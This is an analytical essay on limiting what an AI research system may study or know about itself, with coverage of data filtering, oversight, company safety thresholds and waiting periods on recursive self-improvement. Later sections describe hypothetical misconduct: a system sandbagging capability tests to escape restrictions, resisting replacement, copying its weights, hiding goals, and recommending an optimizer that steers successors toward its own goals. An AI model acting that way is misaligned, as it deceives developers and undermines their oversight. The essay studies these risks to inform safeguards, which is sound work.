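Suppose understanding training makes up 30% of the work and the system does it ten times faster. The work as a whole would then go only 1.37 times faster, or 1.43 times faster if that part took no time. The rest of the time would go to writing production code, preparing data and waiting for large runs to finish.

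Muon's history supports this argument too. Moonshot had to modify the optimizer before it worked well in a large model, and the advantage that had made it attractive seemed to shrink as models grew. Patel and Han also think their figures understate the kind of model research that mainly made larger training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. That work depends on experience with large runs, which a system confined to artificial tasks wouldn't have.

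The first calculation is about how much better models become for a given amount of successful research, and the second is about how long it takes to turn a finding into a working model. At a company with a large cluster, plenty of data and capable coding agents, a restricted system's missing skills would delay the use of its findings, but probably only the company's own rules would prevent it. The delay should shrink as other AI systems get better at the remaining work.

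The missing skills look decisive for a restricted system acting alone. It might know how to set the weight decay of a large language model, but it would have no text to train the model on and no experience running thousands of chips. Restricting the system to artificial tasks would therefore make it much harder for the system to build a successor by itself than for its developer to build one with its help.

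## Limits on what the system may study or know

Confining a system to artificial tasks would limit its skill at building AI, but a developer would still have to decide whether it may study networks at all and what it may know about itself. The line could go in at least four places:

1. Ban all study of neural networks.
2. Ban the study of networks that resemble the system in architecture, optimizer or size.
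3. Deny the system access to its own weights, code and logs.
4. Allow the research, but keep out facts that would let the system identify itself.

Three projects show how much these limits differ. In the first, the system trains a small transformer on clock arithmetic, as Verma did. In the second, it looks for a better optimizer for large language models. In the third, it analyzes its own checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights.

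| Limit | Clock arithmetic | New optimizer | Own checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study of networks | Blocked | Blocked, unless someone poses it as a problem about matrices | Blocked |
| No study of similar networks | Depends on what counts as similar | Blocked at full size, possible in small models | Blocked |
| No access to its own files | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked, but a close relative's checkpoint is allowed |
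| No identifying facts | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the file has no label |

### A ban on all neural networks

A complete ban on studying neural network training would rule out the research that made deep learning science useful for alignment, such as finding out which optimizers favor deceptive networks. It would also hinder other sciences. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is a neural network, so a system that had to improve on it would need to study how to train one. Developers could let the system use networks without examining them, but it would then have trouble finding out why a training run had failed.

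Some research could still be done if it were presented as mathematics. The main calculation in Muon, an optimizer, is a matrix operation. A developer could ask the system for a faster way to do it on a certain chip, and the system could improve the optimizer without ever having encountered a neural network. But somebody else would have to know that the calculation was useful. This approach works less well for the other projects. A checkpoint, for example, is a long list of numbers, and a system that didn't know what the numbers were for could find little in them.

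Scott Garrabrant, a coauthor of *Thoughts on Human Models*, gave an argument about oversight that favors broad bans in a conversation with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, published in 2021. He said it was his main reason for wanting AI without human models, although the earlier essay had left it out. Garrabrant considers modeling people "close" to manipulating them, meaning that an overseer looking inside the system would struggle to tell which it was doing. He thought 20 years of hard work might enable researchers to tell whether a superintelligent system was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was manipulating them or doing its job. On this argument, a developer should exclude the entire subject of people, even though much of it is harmless.

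Garrabrant was talking about humans, but one can extend his point to networks. An overseer might learn to tell a system's thoughts about proteins from its thoughts about neural networks. It would be harder to tell whether a system thinking about transformers was thinking about itself, because it would use the same knowledge for both. If so, a ban on thinking about any neural network would be easier to oversee than a ban only on self-modeling.

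The extension is weaker than the original argument, because physics and human psychology have little in common, whereas neural network training consists of calculus, linear algebra and statistics that most sciences also use. The outer boundary is therefore less clear. Garrabrant's rough idea for detecting human models doesn't carry over either. He suggested looking for something like mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, between the system's internals and people. He added that the right concept might not exist yet. For self-models, this test would always give a positive result. The mutual information between anything and itself is

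I(X; X) = H(X)

where H(X) is the total uncertainty about X. A system's internals carry complete information about the system whether or not it has a self-model, so an overseer would have to find a representation of the system inside the system.

An audience member asked where reasoning about agents in general would belong, since decision theory needn't mention humans. The questioner worried a system with such knowledge might attack whoever was running it, even without knowing they were human. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents scary, though less so than reasoning about people. He feared a system might need to reason about agents to do anything very powerful, which would doom many plans, but he was unsure which parts of that reasoning were unavoidable. Shah thought a developer excluding every kind of reasoning useful for treachery should probably exclude reasoning about agents in general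 too.

That exclusion would hardly affect the projects on clock arithmetic and the optimizer, because neither requires the concept of an agent. But it would rule out studying how training turns a network into an agent, which is much of what alignment researchers want to know.

Shah agreed that a system that stays away from people is easier to oversee, but he would not put resources into the approach. He expected AI to learn general reasoning much more easily from people than through something like evolution, and he thought an approach that relies on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. The exclusion might protect people from a system somewhat smarter than they are. But a far more capable system with goals could want more resources, quickly learn about the people in its way, and act against them. Such a system could presumably learn about itself just as quickly.

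Garrabrant thought the approach deserved more research because it had different risks from the alternatives, none of which satisfied him, but he didn't claim that it would probably work. This is a reasonable case for studying exclusions, but a developer who needs a safe system soon will probably find Shah's objections more persuasive.

### Lists of approved subjects

Developers could use a whitelist of permitted subjects instead of a list of forbidden ones. Arbital considers this for an AI that runs a known algorithm and doesn't improve itself. Human monitors would identify each new subject and decide whether to approve it. If they never approved modeling distant superintelligences or manipulating programmers, that might provide most of the protection needed, as long as the AI never bypassed the whitelist, even by accident.

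Requiring people to approve each new area of modeling is difficult because of the number of decisions. Arbital describes an AI that tries to open a new area of human modeling every second. If each of its 86,400 daily requests takes a minute to check, 60 people have to be checking at all times. Arbital also describes an AI that would detect forbidden modeling problems itself and divert them to a class of permitted models. This would be self-defeating for self-models, because the AI would need to know which models were of itself to screen them out.

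A whitelist of experiments seems more practical for deep learning science than a whitelist of thoughts. Monitors could approve any training run that uses computer-generated data and fewer than a million weights, and a program could check each request. The clock arithmetic would qualify automatically. The optimizer project would need new approvals as the models grew, and the monitors would never approve the checkpoint. But nobody knows the algorithm that a trained network has learned, so the monitors could control which experiments the system ran but not what it concluded from them.

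Paul Christiano, who questioned the behaviorist genie's usefulness and safety under Arbital's article, also thought the idea was too unlikely to matter until researchers had run out of urgent problems. He believed developers would accept such a loss of usefulness only if the world, or a group that had taken it over, were very well coordinated and every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed. This objection is strongest against a ban on studying any neural network, which few AI companies would accept, and much weaker against a limit that barely reduces usefulness, such as keeping a system away from its own files.

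### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers can also enforce a ban before training, by deleting the subject from the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their simplest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Another version sent suspicious documents to a small classifier that could keep the harmless ones. This version used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

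The filtered models scored no better than chance on a test where they couldn't compare the possible answers, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the forbidden material, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. But they answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

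This exception matters a great deal for a system that does experiments, because it could put the results of its own training runs into its prompt and so have the information that the filter removed. Even without any text about neural networks, a system that had learned calculus and programming might work out gradient descent and train a network, but it could not write a program to find out how a virus spreads. A filter should therefore work less well for deep learning science than for biology, unless the developers also prevented the experiments.

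A filter also needs a boundary between what it removes and what it keeps. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They deleted individual tokens rather than whole documents because medical phrases often occur in documents about something else. Even small leaks can matter, as when GPT-2 picked up some French from a few phrases in its English training documents.

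They measured the effect by asking how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = computing power used for the filtered model / computing power an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold from removing tokens and about 30-fold from removing whole documents. Filtering worked better as models grew. The largest models scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, and about as well in other sciences. Developers who filtered out text about neural networks in the same way should expect their models to do somewhat worse in neighboring subjects such as optimization theory.

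Rathi and Radford's models also fit Garrabrant's point about broad exclusions, although here the model, not an overseer, draws the distinction. The filtered models could tell medical words from other words almost as well as unfiltered ones could. After training to refuse medical questions, the models with medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. But they struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Similarly, a system that had never read about networks might learn to decline every question about them, but not to accept questions about clock arithmetic while declining questions about chatbots.

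### A ban on similar networks

A narrower ban would allow some of the research, but its effect depends on which similarities to the system it covers. The small transformer has the same architecture as a large language model but perhaps a hundred-thousandth as many weights. If the ban covers any model with the same architecture, the system can't run the clock arithmetic experiment on a transformer, but it can use Mamba. In Verma's study, Mamba's weight decay threshold was close to the transformer's, so the system would learn nearly the same thing. The ban would work better if the system had to use an older design such as the LSTM, whose threshold was more than twice as high.

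If the system is barred only from studying networks trained with a similar optimizer, the optimizer project is still allowed, because a new optimizer is by definition not the one that trained the system. A limit on network size would restrict the project more. The limit would have to be far below the system's own size, because researchers have predicted good AdamW settings for a model from models less than half as large. Even then, the system might discover a promising optimizer, but it would not learn whether the optimizer's advantage would last in a large model.

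The ban therefore does the most harm to research on large transformers, which matters most for safety because researchers are least sure that toy results hold there. It blocks the checkpoint project completely, because that project studies the system's own weights, which resemble the system more closely than anything else does.

Telling the system about the rule also risks revealing what the system is. If the developers forbid it to study transformers with between 60 and 80 billion weights and explain that it must not study networks like itself, they have told it its architecture and approximate size. They could hide this by banning a much wider range of sizes and several unrelated architectures, but each addition would rule out more research.

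### A ban on the system's own files

A rule that denies a system access to its own weights, code and logs is much easier to define. Under it, the clock arithmetic and the optimizer project go ahead, and only the checkpoint analysis stops. Developers can keep the files on computers that the system can't reach and review the access records. Developers don't need to tell one kind of thought from another, so Garrabrant's problem with oversight doesn't arise in the same way.

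The system would lose a way to find its own faults, but the developers could give the job to another model, as Blandfort and Pawar did successfully with behavioral records. The developers would lose more if the system was their best researcher and nobody else could interpret the weights.

A rule that withholds only the system's own files would still let it study a close relative's checkpoint, and close relatives seem to encode information in much the same way. A developer who wants to keep the system from learning how it works should therefore withhold its siblings and predecessors too. If the aim is only to stop the system from editing or copying itself, it is enough to withhold its own files.

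### Kleene's theorem and Rice's theorem

Two results in mathematical logic seem to threaten any ban on self-knowledge. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can obtain its own complete description without opening any file. According to his recursion theorem, for every computable function *g* with two inputs there is a program *e* such that, for every input *y*,

output of *e* on *y* = *g*(*e*, *y*)

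On the right, *e* stands for the program's own text. A programmer can therefore write "take your own text and count its letters", and some program will do exactly that. This instruction in English uses the same trick:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it, including the quotation. One half tells the reader what to do, and the other half is a quoted copy of the first for the reader to work on. Minsky's machine that prints its own description uses a similar construction.

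Kleene proved that a program can print its own text, but most programs can't. Training a network to predict experiments doesn't require it to memorize its own weights, and memorizing them would be very hard. Reproducing *N* weights exactly would impose about *N* conditions on *N* adjustable numbers, leaving little room to learn anything else. Keeping the files containing its weights from a network therefore does withhold information, even though a programmer could build a machine that didn't need them.

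The other theorem, proved by the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, is that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The property might be that the program answers some question with a correct description of its own design.

Kleene's theorem gives a short proof that no checker can correctly label every program as forbidden or permitted. Suppose one could. Then consider a program that obtains its own text and runs the checker on it. If the checker labels it permitted, the program behaves like some forbidden program, and if the checker labels it forbidden, it behaves like a permitted one. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist. This program is another version of the contrary system, which makes every prediction about itself false.

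But a developer needs to check one network, not every possible program. If the network accepts at most 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and always stops after a fixed number of steps, one could in principle test every input of full length. There are

50,000^100 ≈ 10^470

of them, so nobody will ever do it, but the obstacle is the cost and not Rice's theorem.

A checker can also avoid the theorem by rejecting every program it can't verify. It will then label the contrary program "forbidden", and the program will behave harmlessly, so the checker's mistake is a safe one. Developers can also build systems with limits that are easy to verify, such as having no connection to the computer that stores the weights. Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, not how it computes it. Two programs could give the same loss for a 70-billion-parameter transformer even if only one of them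 represented the transformer as itself, and no test of their answers about the loss would tell them apart.

### A ban on identifying facts

The last option would label the checkpoint "run 17" and let all three projects go ahead, with little loss to the science. The developers would have to remove the system's name, size and maker from its training data, its instructions and the error messages it receives. The system might still recognize the checkpoint by running it and noticing that its output matched what the system would have written, or it might infer its own identity from other hints.

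A ban on self-identification does almost nothing to prevent self-improvement, because a system can improve itself without identifying itself. The ban would be useful mainly if a system that didn't identify itself were less likely to act on its own behalf, for instance by resisting replacement.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence on this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI from the data but kept basic knowledge about it. Their filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. They then told the models to act as AI assistants and gave them thousands of choices between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal to either the developers' goals or its own.

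| Training data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories and articles about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

What a model has read about AI clearly affects how it acts when told that it is an AI. But because the prompt told the models what they were, the experiment doesn't show whether the filtered model would have been slower to identify itself as an AI. The last row may matter more to a developer, since adding about 1% of text in which AI systems behave well worked much better than removing the discussion of AI. This favors telling a system what it is and giving it good examples over trying to keep it ignorant. However, the models only chose between written options and were far less capable than a system that could design its successor.

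O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Self-identification involves both. A model's name is a precise fact that a filter can probably remove. Its tendency to apply statements about AI to itself seems to come mostly from later training, as it did in Šekrst's experiment. Developers would therefore have to control the example conversations in that training at least as carefully as the pretraining data.

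Feedback creates a similar problem. In their conversation, Shah accepted Garrabrant's point that correcting how a system reasons puts more information about people into it than judging only its results. Correcting its reasoning probably also gives it more information about itself. For example, a system told that it trusts small samples too much learns something about itself. Developers could avoid this by telling it only that a training run ended with a high loss, but they would then have less control over how it works.

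### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a research system called "Scientist AI", with "no built-in situational awareness" and no lasting goals. One part generates theories to explain data, and another estimates the probability of an answer to a given question. The system would help with science, check the actions of other AI systems, and help people build smarter AI more safely, so its designers intend it to study AI.

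In their account, a system becomes situationally aware by combining observations about its place in the world with a lasting internal state and the intelligence to reason about both. Each question therefore goes to a fresh copy of the system with no memory of earlier ones. The question shouldn't mention the AI. If that is impossible, it should be about an imaginary world in which the AI is cut off from everything else, much as Byrnes wanted his oracle to imagine scientists with no access to oracles.

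The clock arithmetic fits this design well. A researcher could ask how likely a small transformer is to generalize within 1,000 epochs at a weight decay of 0.1, and the question would not concern the system answering it. The optimizer project also fits if the researcher includes the earlier results in each question. The checkpoint is harder, because the system would be analyzing itself while assuming that it wasn't there.

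That assumption can also break the mathematics. The probability of Y given X is

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If the system is certain that people act on its answers, it assigns P(X) = 0 to the assumption X that they don't. For a question that makes this assumption, the formula for conditional probability gives 0/0, so every answer is equally acceptable. Bengio and colleagues would reject such questions. They would also reject questions whose assumptions are very improbable if an answer could do harm.

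They acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly feeding its answers and new observations back into it, and that this could also give it situational awareness. A research project needs such a loop because each experiment depends on the last. In their design, the system proposes experiments, people carry out or simulate them, and the results go into the data that the system has to explain.

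Even without a memory, such a system could form a theory about itself. Bengio and colleagues favor simpler theories by halving a theory's prior probability for every extra bit in its description. They use this to argue against theories with hidden goals, since 10 extra bits make a theory 2^10 = 1,024 times less probable a priori. But a true theory about the system could make up for its length by explaining the data better. If it gave each of 11 independent observations twice the probability that a simpler theory did, the gain of 2^11 = 2,048 would outweigh the penalty for 10 extra bits.

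Whether the system could model itself depends on the data it studies. A theory about the system explains nothing in papers that people wrote before it existed. But if the system chose the experiments in a long research project, such a theory could explain a lot in the project's records, such as why the project included those experiments and not others.

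## Limits on how the research results are used

A developer could also let the system think about whatever its research requires and limit what comes out of the research. Papers, code and trained networks are easier to inspect than the system's thoughts. Limits on results would also address a gap Hubinger points out in STEM AI, which is that a model that considers only permitted subjects could still create other models that consider forbidden ones.

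### Models that create other models

Hubinger is mainly concerned with models that arise inside another model. A network can learn how to learn and then produce further models as it works. Developers may have checked that the network considers only chemistry, but their check doesn't automatically cover the models it produces. Hubinger says that every approach to inner alignment has this problem of "forwarding" a safety guarantee, but that it is especially serious for STEM AI. This is probably because STEM AI's safety depends so heavily on restricting what the model considers.

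Research on neural network training makes the objection much more direct, because its experiments ordinarily produce trained networks. What a network models depends mostly on its training data. The larger transformer in Verma's study has 85 million weights, about two thirds as many as GPT-2 Small, which writes English. It was trained on clock arithmetic, so it has no information about people. Similar training code run on a collection of novels would produce a network that predicts what people say and do.

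A single study can also produce hundreds or thousands of networks. If each of 1,000 networks independently had a 99.9% chance of respecting the restriction, the chance that all of them did would be

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

For clock arithmetic the risk is close to zero, because the networks are trained only on numbers. A practical rule could therefore limit what data the system may train networks on, and a program could check each run before it starts.

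Hubinger also suggests that developers could try to prevent "mesa-optimization", in which a trained network itself searches for whatever best meets some objective. Alternatively, they could make sure that any such network is "myopic", which means that it chooses its output by a fixed standard and not by the output's consequences. Neither remedy suits this field well. Learned optimizers are built to optimize, so the first remedy could rule out a standard subject of research. Myopia would probably make learned optimizers worse, because researchers want the loss to be low at the end of a long run and not just after the next step.

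A rule about the networks the system trains would also not cover discoveries about how to train networks. A new optimizer, for example, can be a few lines of code that contain no model of people or anything else, but people can still use it to train such models.

### A published optimizer

Suppose a restricted system experiments on small transformers and finds an optimizer with a speedup of 1.4, about the best that Wen, Hall and colleagues measured for any optimizer. Its developer publishes the result, and engineers use the optimizer to train the system's successor. Suppose also, optimistically, that the speedup holds at full size. The successor is then better because of the system's work, even though the system has never considered people, trained a large network or identified itself as a transformer.

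Whether this is recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The restricted system doesn't qualify, because people did most of the design and all of the development.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as any use of AI models to improve the next generation. At one end of the spectrum he describes are routine jobs that AI companies have given to models for years, such as making calculations on chips more efficient or writing code to filter data. At the other end is "full RSI", in which models build their successors, which build theirs, with no human intervention or understanding. The published optimizer counts as RSI under this broad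 definition, but it isn't full RSI because people tested it and decided to use it.

### Company thresholds for AI research

AI companies have policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview of three such policies, describes when inadequate safeguards would lead a company to halt development and deployment. It also describes testing models during training and before and after deployment, and says companies may revise their policies as they learn more. The 2025 editions from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research, though later editions may word them differently.

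In the "AI self-improvement" category of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" level if it helped OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reached "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be an agent better than human research scientists, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

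The published optimizer falls far short of that pace. Even if the length of a generation depended only on training time, the company would need about five independent gains of this size, since 1.4^5 ≈ 5.4. The threshold also requires a lasting change of pace, and a single discovery speeds up progress only once.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one threshold for a model whose use had substantially accelerated AI progress, and another for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. Anthropic's policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and another for a model that could help produce two years of progress, at roughly the earlier pace, in one year. A restricted system would probably not reach the automation thresholds because it couldn't prepare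 data or run a large cluster. It could still reach the acceleration thresholds if it made many discoveries and people used them.

A model can reach these thresholds without having a self-model. But Google DeepMind's framework also had a threshold for "instrumental reasoning", which a model reaches when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that the company can't rule out that the model could undermine human control. This is much closer to a rule about self-knowledge, although it covers only self-knowledge that would help a model evade oversight. The system that discovered the optimizer could stay well below this threshold.

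It is unclear how much any of these policies restrains a company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic promises a good argument for safety in the third version of its policy but decides for itself what counts as one.

### Waiting periods

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal for a waiting period to keep companies short of full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to enhance future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the period substantially.

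Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Amodei said the delay could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

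Both versions depend on whether the model is new and highly capable and on what the company does with it, not on what the model thinks about or knows about itself. A restricted system that isn't at the frontier never has to wait. If it is at the frontier, the wait delays the discovery of the optimizer, but the system can still find it on day 15 and the developer can publish it on day 16.

The two wordings also apply differently to deep learning science. Anthropic's commitment covers research "aimed at" better capabilities. If the system was studying which optimizers favor deceptive networks and happened to find a faster optimizer, the research arguably had a different aim. Amodei's proposed law would cover using a model "to enhance" future models, which could include accidental discoveries. A court would still have to decide whether a company uses the system when its engineers only read the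 system's paper, particularly if another company runs the system.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these waits would gain. The estimates assume that a wait applies to every small improvement in the models, and for the longer wait that it starts in January 2027:

| Waiting period | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
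|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain. The delays are limited, presumably in part because older models can continue the research during each wait. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Häggström considers 14 days wildly inadequate, even on the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude will come after recursive self-improvement takes off, which would make the waits total 84 days.

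Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a cap would affect the restricted system even if that system weren't a frontier model, because its experiments would count toward the limit. But experiments on small transformers use little computing power, so the optimizer might still stay under the cap.

### Bills in the US Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching of the American bills in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of the definition also covers a system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach this level.

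The word "easily" matters for domain restrictions. If a developer could remove the restriction by changing an instruction, the system might legally count as unrestricted. The developer would have a better defense if the system had never learned the forbidden subjects, especially if it resisted retraining as well as the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did.

The bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

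A restricted system that regularly found better optimizers might well have that first trait, whatever it knew about itself. That would depend on how "greatly" is interpreted. Reason mentions an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's role in research, and says even this could be open to debate. One optimizer with a speedup of 1.4 would be a weaker case, but because the bill bans the capacity rather than the discovery, a prosecutor could use the optimizer as evidence of what else the system could do.

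Even if the system was illegal, engineers could legally use the optimizer in a successor that had none of the listed traits, but only after the bill's general pause on advanced AI development had ended. The pause would last until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models.

In November 2026 Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the broader act, according to Reason. That answer leaves open what would count as recursive self-improvement. A ban on AI that builds its own successor without people would permit the published optimizer, but a ban on any use of AI to improve later AI would forbid both the optimizer and the chip calculations that Amodei calls unremarkable.

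Other bills would monitor AI systems rather than ban them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI, track how far AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a press release from Rep. George Whitesides' office, adds that evaluators could ask companies to estimate how much work AI completes without human review. If engineers had reviewed the optimizer before using it, those estimates might not include it.

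The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create an evaluation program under the Secretary of Energy. Its definition of superintelligence includes the potential to modify oneself in ways that circumvent human control. This part of the definition doesn't refer to self-modeling, which is different from self-modification. The learned optimizers that trained each other changed their own group without any concept of themselves, and a system with a detailed self-model might be unable to change anything. The published optimizer doesn't involve self-modification, because the system that found it remains unchanged.

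| Rule | What triggers it | Effect on the system that found the optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "Critical" level (2025) | Fully automated AI research, or five times the 2024 pace | None from one such discovery |
| Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold (2025) | AI use that substantially speeds up AI progress | None unless many discoveries add up |
| Anthropic's wait | A new frontier model and research aimed at capabilities | At most a 14-day delay |
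| Amodei's proposed law | A much stronger frontier model and use to enhance later ones | A delay of 60 to 90 days or more, if it is such a model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, among other traits | A possible ban on the system |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | AI research that AI systems do by themselves | Testing and reporting |

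### The case for rules about capability and speed

Rules about how results are used have the right target if the worry is that AI progress will become too fast to control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to slow capability improvements so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A fast optimizer speeds up those improvements whether it is discovered by a person, a transformer that knows what it is, or a transformer that doesn't.

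GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains why the rate of progress could rise sharply. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, but developers could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of an AI system in parallel. Years of progress might then take months or less.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether software improvements alone could keep such a process going. Roughly, progress accelerates if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles software quality, because the better software then supplies more than enough research effort for the next doubling. They also consider whether a shortage of computing power for experiments or the time needed to train new models would slow the process. Neither the condition for acceleration nor these obstacles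 involve a self-model.

Rules about the pace of progress also cover Drexler's case of several specialized systems that improve AI together. Each system could be below every automation threshold, but a company that measured its overall pace would still notice their combined effect.

Measuring the pace of progress reveals a change only after it has been under way for some time. If progress ran at five times the 2024 rate for three months before anyone was sure of it, the company would already have made as much progress as it would in 15 months at the 2024 rate. Capability tests can warn earlier, but a system's knowledge of itself can interfere with them.

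### Hazards that come from self-knowledge

Any rule that depends on testing works only if the system shows what it can do. A system that recognized a test of its research ability, and understood that a high score would lead to restrictions, could do badly on purpose. To do this, it would need situational awareness and probably some understanding of people. A company that looked only at the score might then exempt the system from the rules meant for it. This is the strongest reason to care about self-models, even if speed is the main concern.

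A system could also pose other risks without speeding up AI research. It might resist replacement, try to copy its own weights, or hide its goals from its developers. A company's thresholds for AI research would not catch a system that did this while working on protein folding. Google DeepMind's threshold for instrumental reasoning might, and so might laws against particular abilities. For example, according to the Sanders and Casar summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands".

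The published optimizer could also carry this risk. The UK's AI Security Institute suspects that the choice of optimizer can make a network more likely to be helpful or deceptive. If so, two optimizers could reach the same loss but produce networks with different tendencies. A system trying to give successors its own goals would have a reason to recommend the optimizer that favored those goals. Engineers who checked only the loss and the training time would find nothing wrong. This is speculative, since nobody knows how to use an optimizer to steer a successor's goals so precisely. An optimizer could also favor harmful behavior by accident, so withholding identifying facts from the system would remove only one possible cause.

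### Results that nobody can take back

A company can stop using a model, delete its weights and revoke access to it. The Sanders and Casar bill also provides for the supervised destruction of superintelligent systems. These measures don't work for a published optimizer, because engineers anywhere can copy the method from the paper, including in countries where the rule doesn't apply.

A better optimizer can also weaken limits on computing power. The Senate's evaluation bill covers systems that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Suppose the successor would have needed 1.3 × 10^26 with the old optimizer. With a speedup of 1.4 it needs

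1.3 × 10^26 / 1.4 ≈ 0.93 × 10^26

so a model of the same ability no longer counts. Lawmakers could lower the limit, but they would have to know about the optimizer and act before companies used it.

The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) has the same weakness. Scher judges that it would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today, but that new development methods could make it less effective. The proposal therefore restricts dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. This could stop the optimizer before anyone published it, but it would also limit what people may study.

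A developer could instead apply the waiting period to the results. Before publishing the optimizer or using it in a large model, engineers would have 60 to 90 days to train small networks with it and with AdamW, and compare the networks' behavior as well as their loss. The wait would apply even if the system wasn't at the frontier and had been looking for something else. But the reviewers would often have to judge findings that are useful for both safety and capability, such as a map of the weight decay values at which transformers generalize.
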